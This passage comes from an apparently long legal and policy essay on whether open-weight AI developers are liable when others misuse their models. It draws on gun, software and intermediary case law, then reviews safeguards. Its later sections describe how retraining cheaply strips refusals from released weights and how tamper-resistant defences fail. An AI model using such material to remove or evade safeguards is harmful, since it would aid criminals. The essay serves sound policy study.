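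The industry's trade association challenged the law before anyone had enforced it against the companies in the case, and the Second Circuit upheld it in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025). The statute fitted the predicate exception on its face because, unlike the nuisance law of the 2008 case, it was written for the gun industry. The challengers had to show that the law was invalid in every possible application, so the ruling leaves them free to contest particular uses of it. Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed with the outcome but complained that New York had "contrived" a broad nuisance law for a single industry, according to Insurance Journal's *Gun Makers Lose Appeal of New York Law* (2025).

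The two sides in that case disagreed about what PLCAA is for. The industry said Congress wanted to end remote theories of liability altogether. New York said Congress wanted to stop judges and juries from inventing such liability, while leaving legislatures free to enact it. The Second Circuit found some support for both views in the Act's list of purposes.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's appeal (Stempel 2026, *US Supreme Court rebuffs challenge to New York law*), which leaves the ruling in force but does not endorse it. Ten states have enacted similar laws since 2021, according to an abstract by the law professor Linda Mullenix posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Mullenix on the States’ Public Nuisance Firearms Statutes*, 2026). In September 2026 the Third Circuit held that the trade association has standing to challenge New Jersey's 2022 law, but did not decide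 whether the law is valid. Turley (2026), in *Lock and [Re-]Loaded*, argues that federal law overrides it and points to earlier nuisance suits that failed even without PLCAA. In one of them, *Chicago v. Beretta* (2004), the Illinois Supreme Court feared that liability would extend to an endless list of manufacturers.

Chicago is suing Glock over pistols that criminals turn into machine guns by adding a small, cheap device. In a court filing, the City of Chicago (2025) compares the Illinois law it relies on to New York's. The suit is relevant to open weights because it concerns whether a maker should be liable for how easily somebody else can alter its product, as the hobbyist did in the haulage case. A discussion draft from the Office of Senator Curtis (2026) would settle the matter in the makers' favour by extending PLCAA to a third party's unlawful "alteration, or modification" of a gun.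 Anyone drafting similar protection for AI developers would need to decide whether to include those words, and to define the protected product carefully. *Judge Rules Magazines Not Covered Under PLCAA* (Knighton, 2026) reports an October 2026 ruling that PLCAA does not cover ammunition magazines. A safe harbour for "models" would raise the same question about add-on files that change a model's behaviour.

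### Files for printing guns

A published design for a printable gun is more like published weights than a gun is, because anyone can copy it and the publisher cannot get it back. In 2013 Cody Wilson's company, Defense Distributed, posted files for a 3D-printable plastic pistol. The US State Department told the company to remove them, arguing that posting them online amounted to exporting arms data without a licence. The company complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and other websites kept copies.

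Wilson sued the department in 2015, backed by the Second Amendment Foundation (Liberty News Now, *3D Printed Gun Designer Files Lawsuit*, 2015), and argued that the government was censoring speech. The federal appeals court for Texas refused in 2016 to suspend the restrictions while the case continued. The majority reasoned that wrongly keeping the restrictions in place would harm the company only temporarily, whereas files wrongly released would stay online permanently. The court did not decide whether the files were protected speech. The department settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but a group of states sued, and a judge in Seattle blocked the release the day before it was due. In 2020 the federal government moved control of such files to the Commerce Department, which still required a license to post them online.

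These cases concern a government's power to stop publication, and none of them decides whether a publisher must compensate someone shot with a printed gun. They are relevant to open weights because a court treated the permanence of release as a reason for caution before publication. Defense Distributed's more recent victory, described in TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026), was an injunction against parts of a federal rule that covers unfinished gun components, not design files.

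States have begun suing those who publish files for 3D-printed guns. In February 2026, California and San Francisco sued Gatalog, an online library whose code can produce more than 150 guns and accessories, according to *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* (Sharp, 2026). A government that sues over distribution itself does not have to trace a particular shooting to a particular download, which is the hardest part of a victim's case, or find out who printed the gun.

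Other measures target what the user needs besides the file. San Diego County sued Polymaker, which makes plastic filament for 3D printers, in October 2026. The county alleges a "strategic business choice" to sell filament to Californians for building illegal weapons. Tom's Hardware's *State of California sues 3D printer filament company Polymaker* describes the county's theory that the company's marketing turned harmless plastic into a regulated "firearm precursor part". A New York law could require printers to include technology that blocks gun printing, as Associated Press' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) reports. The counterpart in AI would be a duty on companies that rent out computing power. It would not cover models run on private machines, though the largest models need hardware that few criminals own.

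A file for printing a pistol has essentially one use, while a general model has many, most of them harmless. This difference favours AI developers, because a court could accept a ban on distributing the file and still be reluctant to hold a developer liable for releasing a model's weights.

### How far the gun analogy holds

Gunmakers sell through licensed distributors and dealers, put serial numbers on their products and can stop supplying a business that misbehaves. Lawsuits and undercover stings seem to have made some dealers more careful. The claim that *Hamilton* left open depends on gunmakers' continuing relationship with these sellers, and so do many of the "reasonable controls" in New York's law. Examples collected by the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner include screening buyers, preventing theft and refusing sales to straw purchasers. An open-weight developer that learns a criminal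 gang is using its model has no further shipments to withhold. Negligent entrustment would therefore rarely apply to a public release, though it might if the developer had first given the weights to a recipient it had reason to distrust. Companies that host or run models are more like gun dealers, because they can still turn a customer away.

A developer that publishes a model's weights chooses to give up control over how the model is used. It could instead offer the same model from its own servers and cut off users who abuse it, whereas a gunmaker cannot sell a gun and keep it on its own premises. That choice weakens the argument, which developers will make, that they should owe less than gunmakers because they have less control over what happens later. The *Hamilton* court asked whether the defendants were "realistically in a position to prevent the wrongs". A developer deciding whether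 to publish is in such a position, at least if the criminal would have no good substitute for the model.

Some of the court's other reasons for finding no duty apply to open-weight developers better than others. The fear of limitless liability applies at least as strongly to a model that anyone in the world can download, and so does the concern about lawful users, who would lose access if developers stopped publishing. The court also deferred to a federal system of dealer licences and background checks. No similar system screens the people who download weights, so a judge has less reason to leave the problem to regulators. The decision in *Hamilton* also rested partly on a lack of evidence. A plaintiff with the developer's own test results showing that the model could carry out the kind of attack that occurred would start with stronger evidence than Fox had.

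The rejection of market-share liability carries over almost intact, since models are no more interchangeable than guns and their developers take different precautions.

*Soto*'s advertising theory transfers best because it depends on what the company said, not on its control over later users. A developer that promoted its weights as a tool for breaking into other people's computers could face a similar claim, and PLCAA would not block it. Boies Schiller Flexner gives a comparable example from New York's suit against sellers of gun parts, one of which allegedly advertised its products as "UNSERIALIZED UNREGISTERED UNTRACEABLE". The hobbyist in the haulage case might well have advertised the altered model similarly. The original developer probably did not, in which case this claim against it would fail. The court's refusal to impose liability merely for selling a legal rifle also helps such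 a developer. However, the judges dismissed the failed claims under a mixture of Connecticut law and PLCAA, so the decision is not a clear precedent on the common law.

Developers will also cite the Mexico case, which does support them against claims of aiding and abetting. Posting weights for everyone on the same terms closely resembles the even-handed supply that the Supreme Court called indifference, and knowing that some users will be criminals is not the same as wanting them to succeed. But Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting because PLCAA blocked its simpler claim that the makers had failed to take reasonable care. The haulage firm could bring that simpler claim against the developer without proving that the developer wanted anyone robbed.

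## What the cases against software authors and online services show

Software authors have rarely had to compensate third parties for what other people did with their programs, even though Congress has never given them a liability shield like the one it gave gunmakers. Ordinary contract and tort law has been enough to protect them. Online services have relied on case law and on Section 230, a federal immunity that may not cover AI developers.

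### Why strangers rarely recover from software authors

Open-source licences almost always disclaim liability. The MIT licence, one of the most common, provides software "as is" and disclaims its authors' liability for any claim arising from it. That may stop the hobbyist in the haulage case from suing the developer, but the haulage firm never accepted the licence, so it gave up no right to sue. Disclaimers have protected software authors mainly because the people harmed by bad software are usually its users. A developer could add a clause requiring users to reimburse it for outsiders' claims, but it could recover only as much as the user can pay.

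A warning to users can still defeat a stranger's claim. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters, who had not used the chatbot, sued for defamation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because its warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact, and partly because Walters had not shown that the company was careless. The ruling is less help to the developer in the haulage firm's case, because a warning can make a false statement less believable but does not reduce the harm from a break-in.

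The firm's larger problem is the economic-loss rule, which limits negligence claims for purely financial loss. In most American states, the rule usually defeats a claimant who has suffered no injury or property damage and has no contract or other special relationship with the defendant. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and the company that had chartered the ship could not use it for about two weeks. The US Supreme Court held that the company could recover nothing from the dry dock because it did not own the propeller.

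Judges fear that financial losses will spread without limit. In a 1931 case about careless auditors, Benjamin Cardozo, then New York's chief judge, warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Liability for published weights would fit that description well. Judges also reason that businesses can protect themselves through contracts and insurance. The haulage firm could have insured itself against cybercrime, but it could hardly have negotiated a contract with a developer it had never heard of.

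Some states make exceptions. In *Lone Star National Bank v. Heartland Payment Systems* (2013), hackers had stolen card data from a payment processor, and the banks that issued the cards had to replace them and refund fraudulent charges. A federal appeals court, applying New Jersey law, let the banks' negligence claim go ahead because Heartland could foresee which banks would suffer, their number was limited, and they might have had no other remedy. The haulage firm meets only the last of these conditions, because a hacking model might harm any business with a bank account.

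If the criminal had also wrecked the firm's computers, the firm might recover for that damage, though courts disagree about whether data alone counts as property. Otherwise, the firm has a reason to accuse the developer of helping a thief rather than of carelessness, because the economic-loss rule generally does not apply to theft or fraud. But the firm then has to prove much more about what the developer knew.

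### Code used by fraudsters and money launderers

Buyers of worthless cryptocurrency faced that difficulty in *Risley v. Uniswap*. Uniswap Labs created an exchange that runs on smart contracts, programs that execute trades automatically on a blockchain. The National Law Review's *Token Fraud Decision Sets Limits on Crypto Platform Liability* (2026) explains that anyone can issue a new token there by pairing it with an established one in a pool that others trade against. Some issuers waited for buyers and then emptied the pool, which left the new token worthless. Others talked up the price and then sold.

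The buyers could not find out who the issuers were, so they sued Uniswap Labs, its chief executive and its investors. Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed the suit in 2023, writing that the plaintiffs wanted a scapegoat because "the defendants they truly seek are unidentifiable", as CryptoSlate reports. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2025) upheld the dismissal of the federal securities claims, agreeing that holding the drafter of a smart contract liable under securities law for a stranger's misuse of the platform "defies logic". According to Croke Fairchild's *Platform ≠ Participant* (2026), the judges considered the contracts "collateral" to the scams and the chief executive's promotional posts too remote from any particular sale. But they told Failla to decide the state-law claims.

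The buyers then accused Uniswap of aiding and abetting fraud, among other things. They had to show that a fraud took place and that Uniswap knew of it and gave it substantial help. In March 2026, Failla dismissed these claims too. Complaints that reached Uniswap after a scam did not prove that it knew of that scam in time to advance or conceal it. The buyers also argued that Uniswap had deliberately avoided finding out, but they could not point to a fact that it had suspected and then declined to confirm. Providing a marketplace did not count as substantial help. Failla compared Uniswap to a bank that a money launderer uses and to WhatsApp when a drug dealer arranges a sale on it.

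An open-weight developer has a stronger defence than Uniswap did, at least against this kind of claim, because it may never hear of the crime. Trades on a blockchain are public, and Uniswap had received complaints about specific tokens. However, the fraud claims did not depend on whether Uniswap had taken reasonable care, so the case is little guide to how a court would treat a negligence claim by someone with a physical injury.

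Tornado Cash is a mixer, which pools cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders cannot easily match withdrawals to deposits. In 2020 its developers set up the core smart contracts so that nobody, including themselves, could alter them or switch them off. North Korean hackers were among its users, and the US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022. Six other users challenged the sanctions in court. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the sanctions law covers only property, and that code is not property if nobody can control it or keep others from using it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

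That ruling did not protect the people who wrote the code. Prosecutors had charged one of them, Roman Storm, with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The case went to Failla, who refused to dismiss it. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm on the licensing charge but could not agree on the other two, which left prosecutors free to retry him on those. The following month Storm asked Failla to overturn the conviction. A Dutch court had already sentenced another developer, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison for money laundering. The judges held Pertsev responsible for how the software worked, even though nobody could stop it, because the developers had built it that way.

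None of these rulings requires a software author to compensate a victim of theft. The American prosecution also concerned more than publishing code, since Storm and the other founders ran a website through which people used the contracts, and the founders stood to profit from a related token. A laboratory that only posts weights has a smaller continuing role, but if it also runs a hosted version, sells support or collects fees from businesses using the weights, a plaintiff has more conduct to cite. The Dutch reasoning is more worrying for developers because it treats their inability to intervene as something they chose.

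### What the intermediary cases require

Copyright cases have produced most of the American law on when a supplier of general-purpose technology faces contributory liability for what its customers do. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, traces the Supreme Court's cases back to a 1911 decision against a film company that had made an unauthorised version of *Ben Hur* and advertised it to theatres. The Court held the company liable because it had invited the infringing shows, but distinguished an ordinary seller, such as a liquor merchant, whose "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" that a buyer plans something illegal is not enough for liability.

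Sony was closer to the liquor merchant. Universal and Disney sued it because people used its Betamax video recorder to copy television programmes. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), the majority noted that Sony's only contact with users was at the moment of sale. The studios' case rested on constructive knowledge, meaning that Sony should have known some customers would infringe. The Court borrowed a rule from patent law and held, by 5 votes to 4, that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". A stricter rule would in effect have let the owners of some television programmes control the sale of video recorders.

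Grokster and StreamCast tried to take advantage of that rule. An earlier service, Napster, had kept a central index of the music files its users shared, and an appeals court held that it was probably liable because it could have used the index to block infringement. Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that needed no central index, so they could not see which files people copied. The opinion in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) describes a study in which nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted. Two lower courts still ruled for the companies, because the software had lawful uses and the companies did not know of specific infringements in time to act.

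The Supreme Court reversed unanimously, holding that a company that distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement, even if the device also has lawful uses. There was plenty of evidence that both companies had this object. Both had courted Napster's former users and helped people who asked how to play copyrighted films. StreamCast had drafted advertisements offering a way around Napster's expected closure, which the Court counted as evidence of its purpose even though they may never have run. Neither company tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both sold advertising, so they earned more as people used the software more. Those last two facts alone would not have been enough. In a footnote, the Court said that a company is not liable merely for failing to prevent infringement if its product has substantial lawful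 uses and there is no other evidence of intent.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose after a member of the Islamic State group (ISIS) murdered people at an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that covers anyone who aids and abets international terrorism by knowingly giving substantial assistance. The family claimed that the companies knew ISIS was using their services to recruit and raise money (Willamette Law Online, *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, 2023). The Supreme Court ruled for the companies. It required conscious and culpable participation in a wrongful act, the same test that later defeated Mexico's suit against the gunmakers. Mayer Brown (2023) points out that the help must relate to the specific act that injured the plaintiff, so helping a terrorist group in general is not enough. The Court left some room for holding companies liable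 when their help to a group is so pervasive and systematic that they share responsibility for everything the group does.

Courts have applied this strictly. Freshfields' *Another Court Rejects ATA Claims After the Second Circuit’s Decision in Ashley* describes a 2026 ruling for Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The plaintiffs alleged that Binance had deliberately broken regulations, encouraged customers to evade sanctions and tipped off account holders linked to terrorist groups. The court found even these allegations insufficient without a connection to the attacks that harmed the plaintiffs.

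In March 2026 the Supreme Court went further in *Cox v. Sony Music* (full text on FindLaw). Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, record companies and other music copyright owners sent it 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection used to infringe copyright. According to Sony, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement in that time and hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement identified to it. A jury awarded $1 billion. An appeals court set the amount aside but agreed that Cox was liable for continuing to serve customers it knew would infringe.

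All nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable only if it intended customers to use the service to infringe. A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or tailored the service to it. Ochoa notes that for over 50 years appeals courts had accepted a looser test, under which a supplier was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. The majority seems to have rejected that test.

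Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the majority had needlessly ruled out other common-law claims. Sotomayor would have let a plaintiff prove intent from definite enough knowledge alone. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person, may be liable for aiding the shooting even without wanting anybody hurt. Cox still won on this view because it knew which connections people had used but not who had used them.

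The disagreement matters to anyone drafting a safe harbour for AI developers. In 1998 Congress protected internet providers from copyright claims if they adopted a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Cox's lawyer conceded at argument that this protection would have no effect under the rule the majority later adopted. A provider that is not liable for serving known infringers has no reason to meet conditions for avoiding liability. A safe harbour for laboratories that test their models would fail for the same reason if courts had already decided that untested releases carried no liability.

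### Knowing that somebody will misuse the weights

A developer that publishes a general model, knowing that some unidentified people will use it for crime, would probably escape contributory liability under any of these cases. The model has substantial lawful uses, which satisfies *Sony*. Posting it on the same terms for everyone is not inducement, so *Grokster* does not apply. *Taamneh* requires that the defendant knowingly joined in a particular crime, and the developer has not. *Cox* rejects liability for knowledge alone, even where the supplier knows far more about the misuse than an open-weight developer ever will.

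The best reply relies on the certainty that Sotomayor described. If ten million people download a capable model, the developer can be practically sure that one of them will commit a crime with it, and the law sometimes treats people as intending a result they know is practically certain. But the commentary to the Third Restatement recommends keeping that principle for cases where the harm will fall on a particular person or a small group in one area. Without such a limit, every car manufacturer would be treated as intending the deaths it can predict from accident statistics. Sotomayor also wanted the defendant to know who the wrongdoers were, and a developer that releases weights to the public doesn't know that.

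As Ochoa explains, the Supreme Court has accepted deliberate ignorance in place of knowledge in patent cases if the defendant believed that a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Recklessness is not enough. A developer that suspected a business customer of fraud and ordered staff not to look into it might meet this standard. A developer that skipped its hacking tests before a public release probably would not. Skipping them is much better evidence of negligence, since the tests would have shown what the model could do, not who was going to commit which crime.

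*Grokster* is the main danger for developers because it makes their private messages relevant as evidence of intent. If a laboratory's staff joked that removing a model's refusals would win over users banned from hosted models, and then helped people remove them, the laboratory would look a lot like StreamCast, one of the defendants in that case. Releasing the model without safeguards would not establish liability by itself, but it would reinforce the other evidence.

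The hobbyist in the haulage case is more exposed to liability than the developer. The altered copy was probably not "tailored" to crime in the sense used in *Cox*, because a model stripped of its refusals can still do lawful work, and security researchers want such models. A model trained only to write fraudulent emails might meet that description. The firm could still argue inducement if the hobbyist advertised the copy as a way to break into company networks.

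*Cox* and *Sony* interpret the Copyright Act, so a court hearing a claim about theft need not follow them. Ochoa expects defendants to argue that *Cox* also applies to trademark law, where a supplier can be liable if it keeps serving a particular merchant it knows is infringing. They will probably make the same argument in tort cases. The trademark rule would make some providers of hosted models liable, but almost never the publisher of a weights file.

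### Section 230 and claims about design

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A website is therefore generally not liable for a libellous post by a user, although a newspaper that printed the same words as a letter could be. Courts have read the law broadly, and it blocks many claims that a site should have removed harmful material. Congress has since removed this protection for some sex trafficking claims.

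The website that distributed the hobbyist's altered model has a good argument for immunity, because the hobbyist supplied the file. The original developer's argument is much weaker, because the haulage firm is complaining about weights the developer itself made and published, not information from someone else. The statute also protects only providers of an "interactive computer service", which Congress defined in terms of giving multiple users access to a server. A developer whose model runs on a criminal's rented machine may not be providing one.

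A hosted chatbot raises a harder question about who created its output. Under Section 230, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider and has no immunity for it. A model composes new text, whereas a search engine mostly points to existing text. Companies can still argue that the user wrote the prompt, that other people wrote the training data and that the model is a neutral tool. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 hearing that generated content goes beyond what the law protects, and the two legislators who wrote the law have said that it does not cover generative AI. The Supreme Court has not decided the question. A company might still have immunity when its chatbot merely quotes a web page.

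Plaintiffs can also get around Section 230 immunity by suing over a product's design, even where third-party content is involved. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) arose from a car crash at well over 100 miles an hour that killed three young men. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat and was using a filter that displayed the car's speed on a photo or video. Parents of two of the men alleged that many users expected the app to reward them for reaching 100 miles an hour. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because the parents were suing Snap as a product designer and Snap could have removed the filter or the incentive without monitoring users' posts.

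This works less well when a user attacks someone who wasn't using the service. *Daniel v. Armslist* (2019) concerned a man who bought a gun through a classified-advertising website, despite a court order not to possess one, and killed his wife and two other people. His stepdaughter argued that the site's designers had made illegal purchases easy, for example by letting buyers search for private sellers, who did not have to run background checks. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that Section 230 barred the claim because it depended on the seller's advertisement, which the design features only helped the killer find.

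In two 2025 rulings, courts rejected claims that social media companies were liable for radicalising mass shooters. In *M.P. v. Meta*, the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting claimed that Facebook's algorithms had radicalised the gunman. A federal appeals court rejected her claim under Section 230 and found that she had not adequately connected Facebook's conduct to the murder. In *Patterson v. Meta*, survivors and relatives of people killed in the 2022 Buffalo supermarket shooting argued that social media companies had drawn the gunman into racist material by designing their products to be addictive. A New York appeals court dismissed the claims three to two. In both cases, other users had written the material that allegedly radicalised the killer.

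An AI developer would find it harder to make that argument. If a model gives a criminal working attack code, the harm doesn't depend on another user's post. The claim then resembles *Lemmon*, in which the company's own feature allegedly encouraged dangerous behavior. But the court in *Lemmon* decided only that Section 230 did not block the suit. The parents still had to prove that Snap's design was negligent and had caused the deaths, and a victim suing an open-weight developer would also have to prove negligence and causation.

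### Where the cases agree and conflict

Courts have repeatedly acknowledged that the wrongdoers are out of reach, but have not treated this as sufficient reason to make a supplier pay. In *Grokster* the Supreme Court said that suing the distributor might be the only practical way to enforce a copyright, but it still required proof of an unlawful purpose. In *Cox* it accepted that suing individuals did little to stop infringement, but still ruled against the record companies. Failla said much the same of the token buyers. The haulage firm therefore cannot win merely because the criminal has vanished. Making the developer pay whatever the misuser cannot, a rule of residual liability, would almost certainly require legislation.

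Courts treat missing safeguards differently depending on the claim. Under *Grokster*, failing to build them does not make a supplier liable without other evidence of intent. But a plaintiff may rest a design claim entirely on that failure. A developer that releases a model with no protection against retraining might therefore defeat a claim that it helped a hacker but lose a claim that it designed the model carelessly. Legislators choose between these results when they decide whether a statute should punish "knowingly" assisting misuse or failing to take reasonable care.

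The cases also give developers reasons both to learn about their users and to avoid learning about them. In Sotomayor's view, Cox escaped liability because it didn't know who was using each connection, and it helped Uniswap that it didn't know about particular frauds until it was too late. A supplier facing only contributory liability is therefore safer knowing little, but in negligence, failing to find out can itself be the breach. Open release sharpens this conflict. It protects the developer from the accusation that it knew about a particular criminal, but a plaintiff can argue, much as the Dutch court reasoned about Tornado Cash, that the developer chose to be unable to intervene.

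## Establishing which precautions a developer could have taken

To win in negligence, the haulage firm has to name a precaution the developer should have taken but didn't. The court will ask what that precaution would have cost and how much it would have helped after someone else altered the model. Economists need the same facts to predict how much developers will spend on precautions. Most of the evidence on safeguards dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from laboratory tests. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues say that a key gap in the evidence is how well these safeguards work in the real world.

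### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A language model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it processes a large collection of text. If the developer removes dangerous documents before that stage, the weights contain much less of that material for a later user to extract.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological weapons. A keyword list flagged about one document in twelve. The strictest filter removed all of these, while a milder one used a small classifier to keep some for the late stage of training. The researchers then tried to teach the finished models the missing material, in up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments).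 The filtered models resisted this substantially, and withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by the best defences added after pretraining. Filtering did not harm the models' other abilities. It used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips.

The filtered models could still use dangerous text that someone included with a question. They were also small by current standards, and the benchmark measured harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

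Filtering whole documents also wastes good text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Token filtering weakened their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, so much in medicine that a model trained on unfiltered text could match it there with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Matching a document-filtered model took about one thirtieth. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging for much larger ones, though nobody has published a comparable test at that scale.

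Partial data filtering may achieve nothing. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared the larger gpt-oss model with another OpenAI model of similar general ability, trained without this cut, and found no substantial difference in biology. A developer that says only that it filtered its data has therefore not shown much. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, complain that developers often don't report how much data they removed, which makes their results hard to compare.

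None of this helps the haulage firm much, because its loss came from hacking. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit a harmful ability that is closely tied to a useful one, as hacking is to network defence. But some developers deliberately train their models in hacking skills. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai trained its GLM-5.3 model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. A plaintiff could object to that extra training without having to prove that a filter would have worked.

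A newer method might let a developer keep a model's dangerous knowledge while withholding it from the public. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, confined each kind of knowledge to a separate part of the model that the developer can switch off. In principle, a developer could publish the weights without that part and offer the full model to vetted customers on its own servers. The researchers tested models of up to 5 billion parameters and call the work preliminary, so a court could hardly blame a developer for not using the method in 2026.

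### Refusals, and attempts to make them last

Refusal training comes after pretraining and, as Anthropic points out, guards against dangerous output without changing what the model knows. Wallace and colleagues retrained a copy of gpt-oss and cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero, while its scores on general benchmarks held up. Developers can also supply a separate program that screens questions and answers, but anyone who runs the model can leave it out.

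These measures still stop some casual users and some accidents, and not every developer takes them. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 would help develop software that exploits security flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that another Chinese model did not refuse when British and American government testers asked it to assist with offensive hacking. A victim of an unskilled criminal who used such a model exactly as published would have a fairly simple complaint against the developer. The haulage firm would not have such a simple complaint, because the hobbyist had removed the refusals before the criminal used the model.

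Researchers have therefore tried to make safeguards harder to remove, either by simulating attacks during training or by scrambling the model's dangerous knowledge. They often claim that their defences survive retraining on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other teams test these defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps of retraining, and those that last longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge. Even resistance to thousands of steps may offer little protection, since retraining on that scale can take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Suitable training data might be harder to get, but nobody knows how much that slows an attacker. A small expense might deter a criminal who has to remove the safeguards alone, but not one who can download a copy that a hobbyist has already altered.

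Ramakrishnan's view that tamper-resistant weights do not yet offer a safer design is therefore right for hacking but more doubtful for biology, where filtering training data has worked better than anything developers add later. *Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, lists no tamper-resistant safeguards for the weights that Google, Meta and xAI had released.

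### Testing a deliberately worsened copy

A developer that cannot keep its safeguards in place can still test what the model does without them. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI built the kind of modified version it feared an attacker would make. Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker would have expert staff and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained copies to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, with access to tools such as a web browser.

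OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions. The first question is whether an attacker could bring the model up to OpenAI's "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The copies that OpenAI had modified to be more dangerous generally scored lower than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was itself below that level. The second question is whether publication would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as the version OpenAI meant to publish. The modified copy scored slightly higher than those rivals, but the testers had not modified the rivals in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerates its lead.

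The American company Thinking Machines ran a less demanding test than OpenAI's on its Inkling models in 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes copies trained to comply with harmful requests, but mentions no attempt to make them better at biology or hacking. The company also gave four outside organisations early access, and concluded that publishing the models would probably add no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. An expert witness could fairly ask why Thinking Machines had not gone as far as OpenAI. The company could answer that Inkling was well short of the most capable models, and that a bigger test costs more.

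*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's proposed criteria for evaluation, and most met none. Developers may cite this finding to show that they followed industry practice. Industry practice is relevant but not decisive, because a court can find a whole industry careless. In 1932, an American appeals court did so when it held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that few tugs then had.

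The test does not make a model safer by itself, but the developer can act on the result. No known safeguard would reliably have stopped the hobbyist, so the haulage firm's best argument is probably that the developer failed to test the model.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a model in stages. It can first let a small group use the model on its servers, then open it to the public under monitoring, perhaps let customers retrain it there, and publish the weights last. Until that last stage, the developer keeps the controls that hosting provides, and network defenders have time to find and fix flaws.

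In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. It gave selected security partners access first. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company also published a record of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights after the two weeks of evaluation.

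*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a model of structured access, but Z.ai staff helped write it. Two weeks is a short time for 269 projects to fix their code and for users to install the fixes. Leading open-weight models already trail the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months on AISI's tests, so another two weeks adds little. The developer loses some sales and goodwill by waiting, and the delay's protective effect mostly ends once the weights are out. Thinking Machines, which favours staged release, admits that it has not settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

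### Licences and support after release

Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which does not restrict how people use the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of 500 leading models have similarly permissive licences, while 17.8% have custom licences that forbid certain uses. Developers who want to call a licence "open source" have little choice but to leave out such restrictions, because the usual definition does not let them exclude any field of use.

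Some licences are meant to keep applying as a model passes from one user to another. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), which covers an open model for writing code, describes terms that require anyone who shares a modified version to include the same or similar restrictions. Tse and colleagues note that people often leave out such restrictions when they upload altered copies. A licence costs little to write and may influence businesses and hosting companies, which have reputations to protect. But a plaintiff would struggle to show that a missing clause caused a theft.

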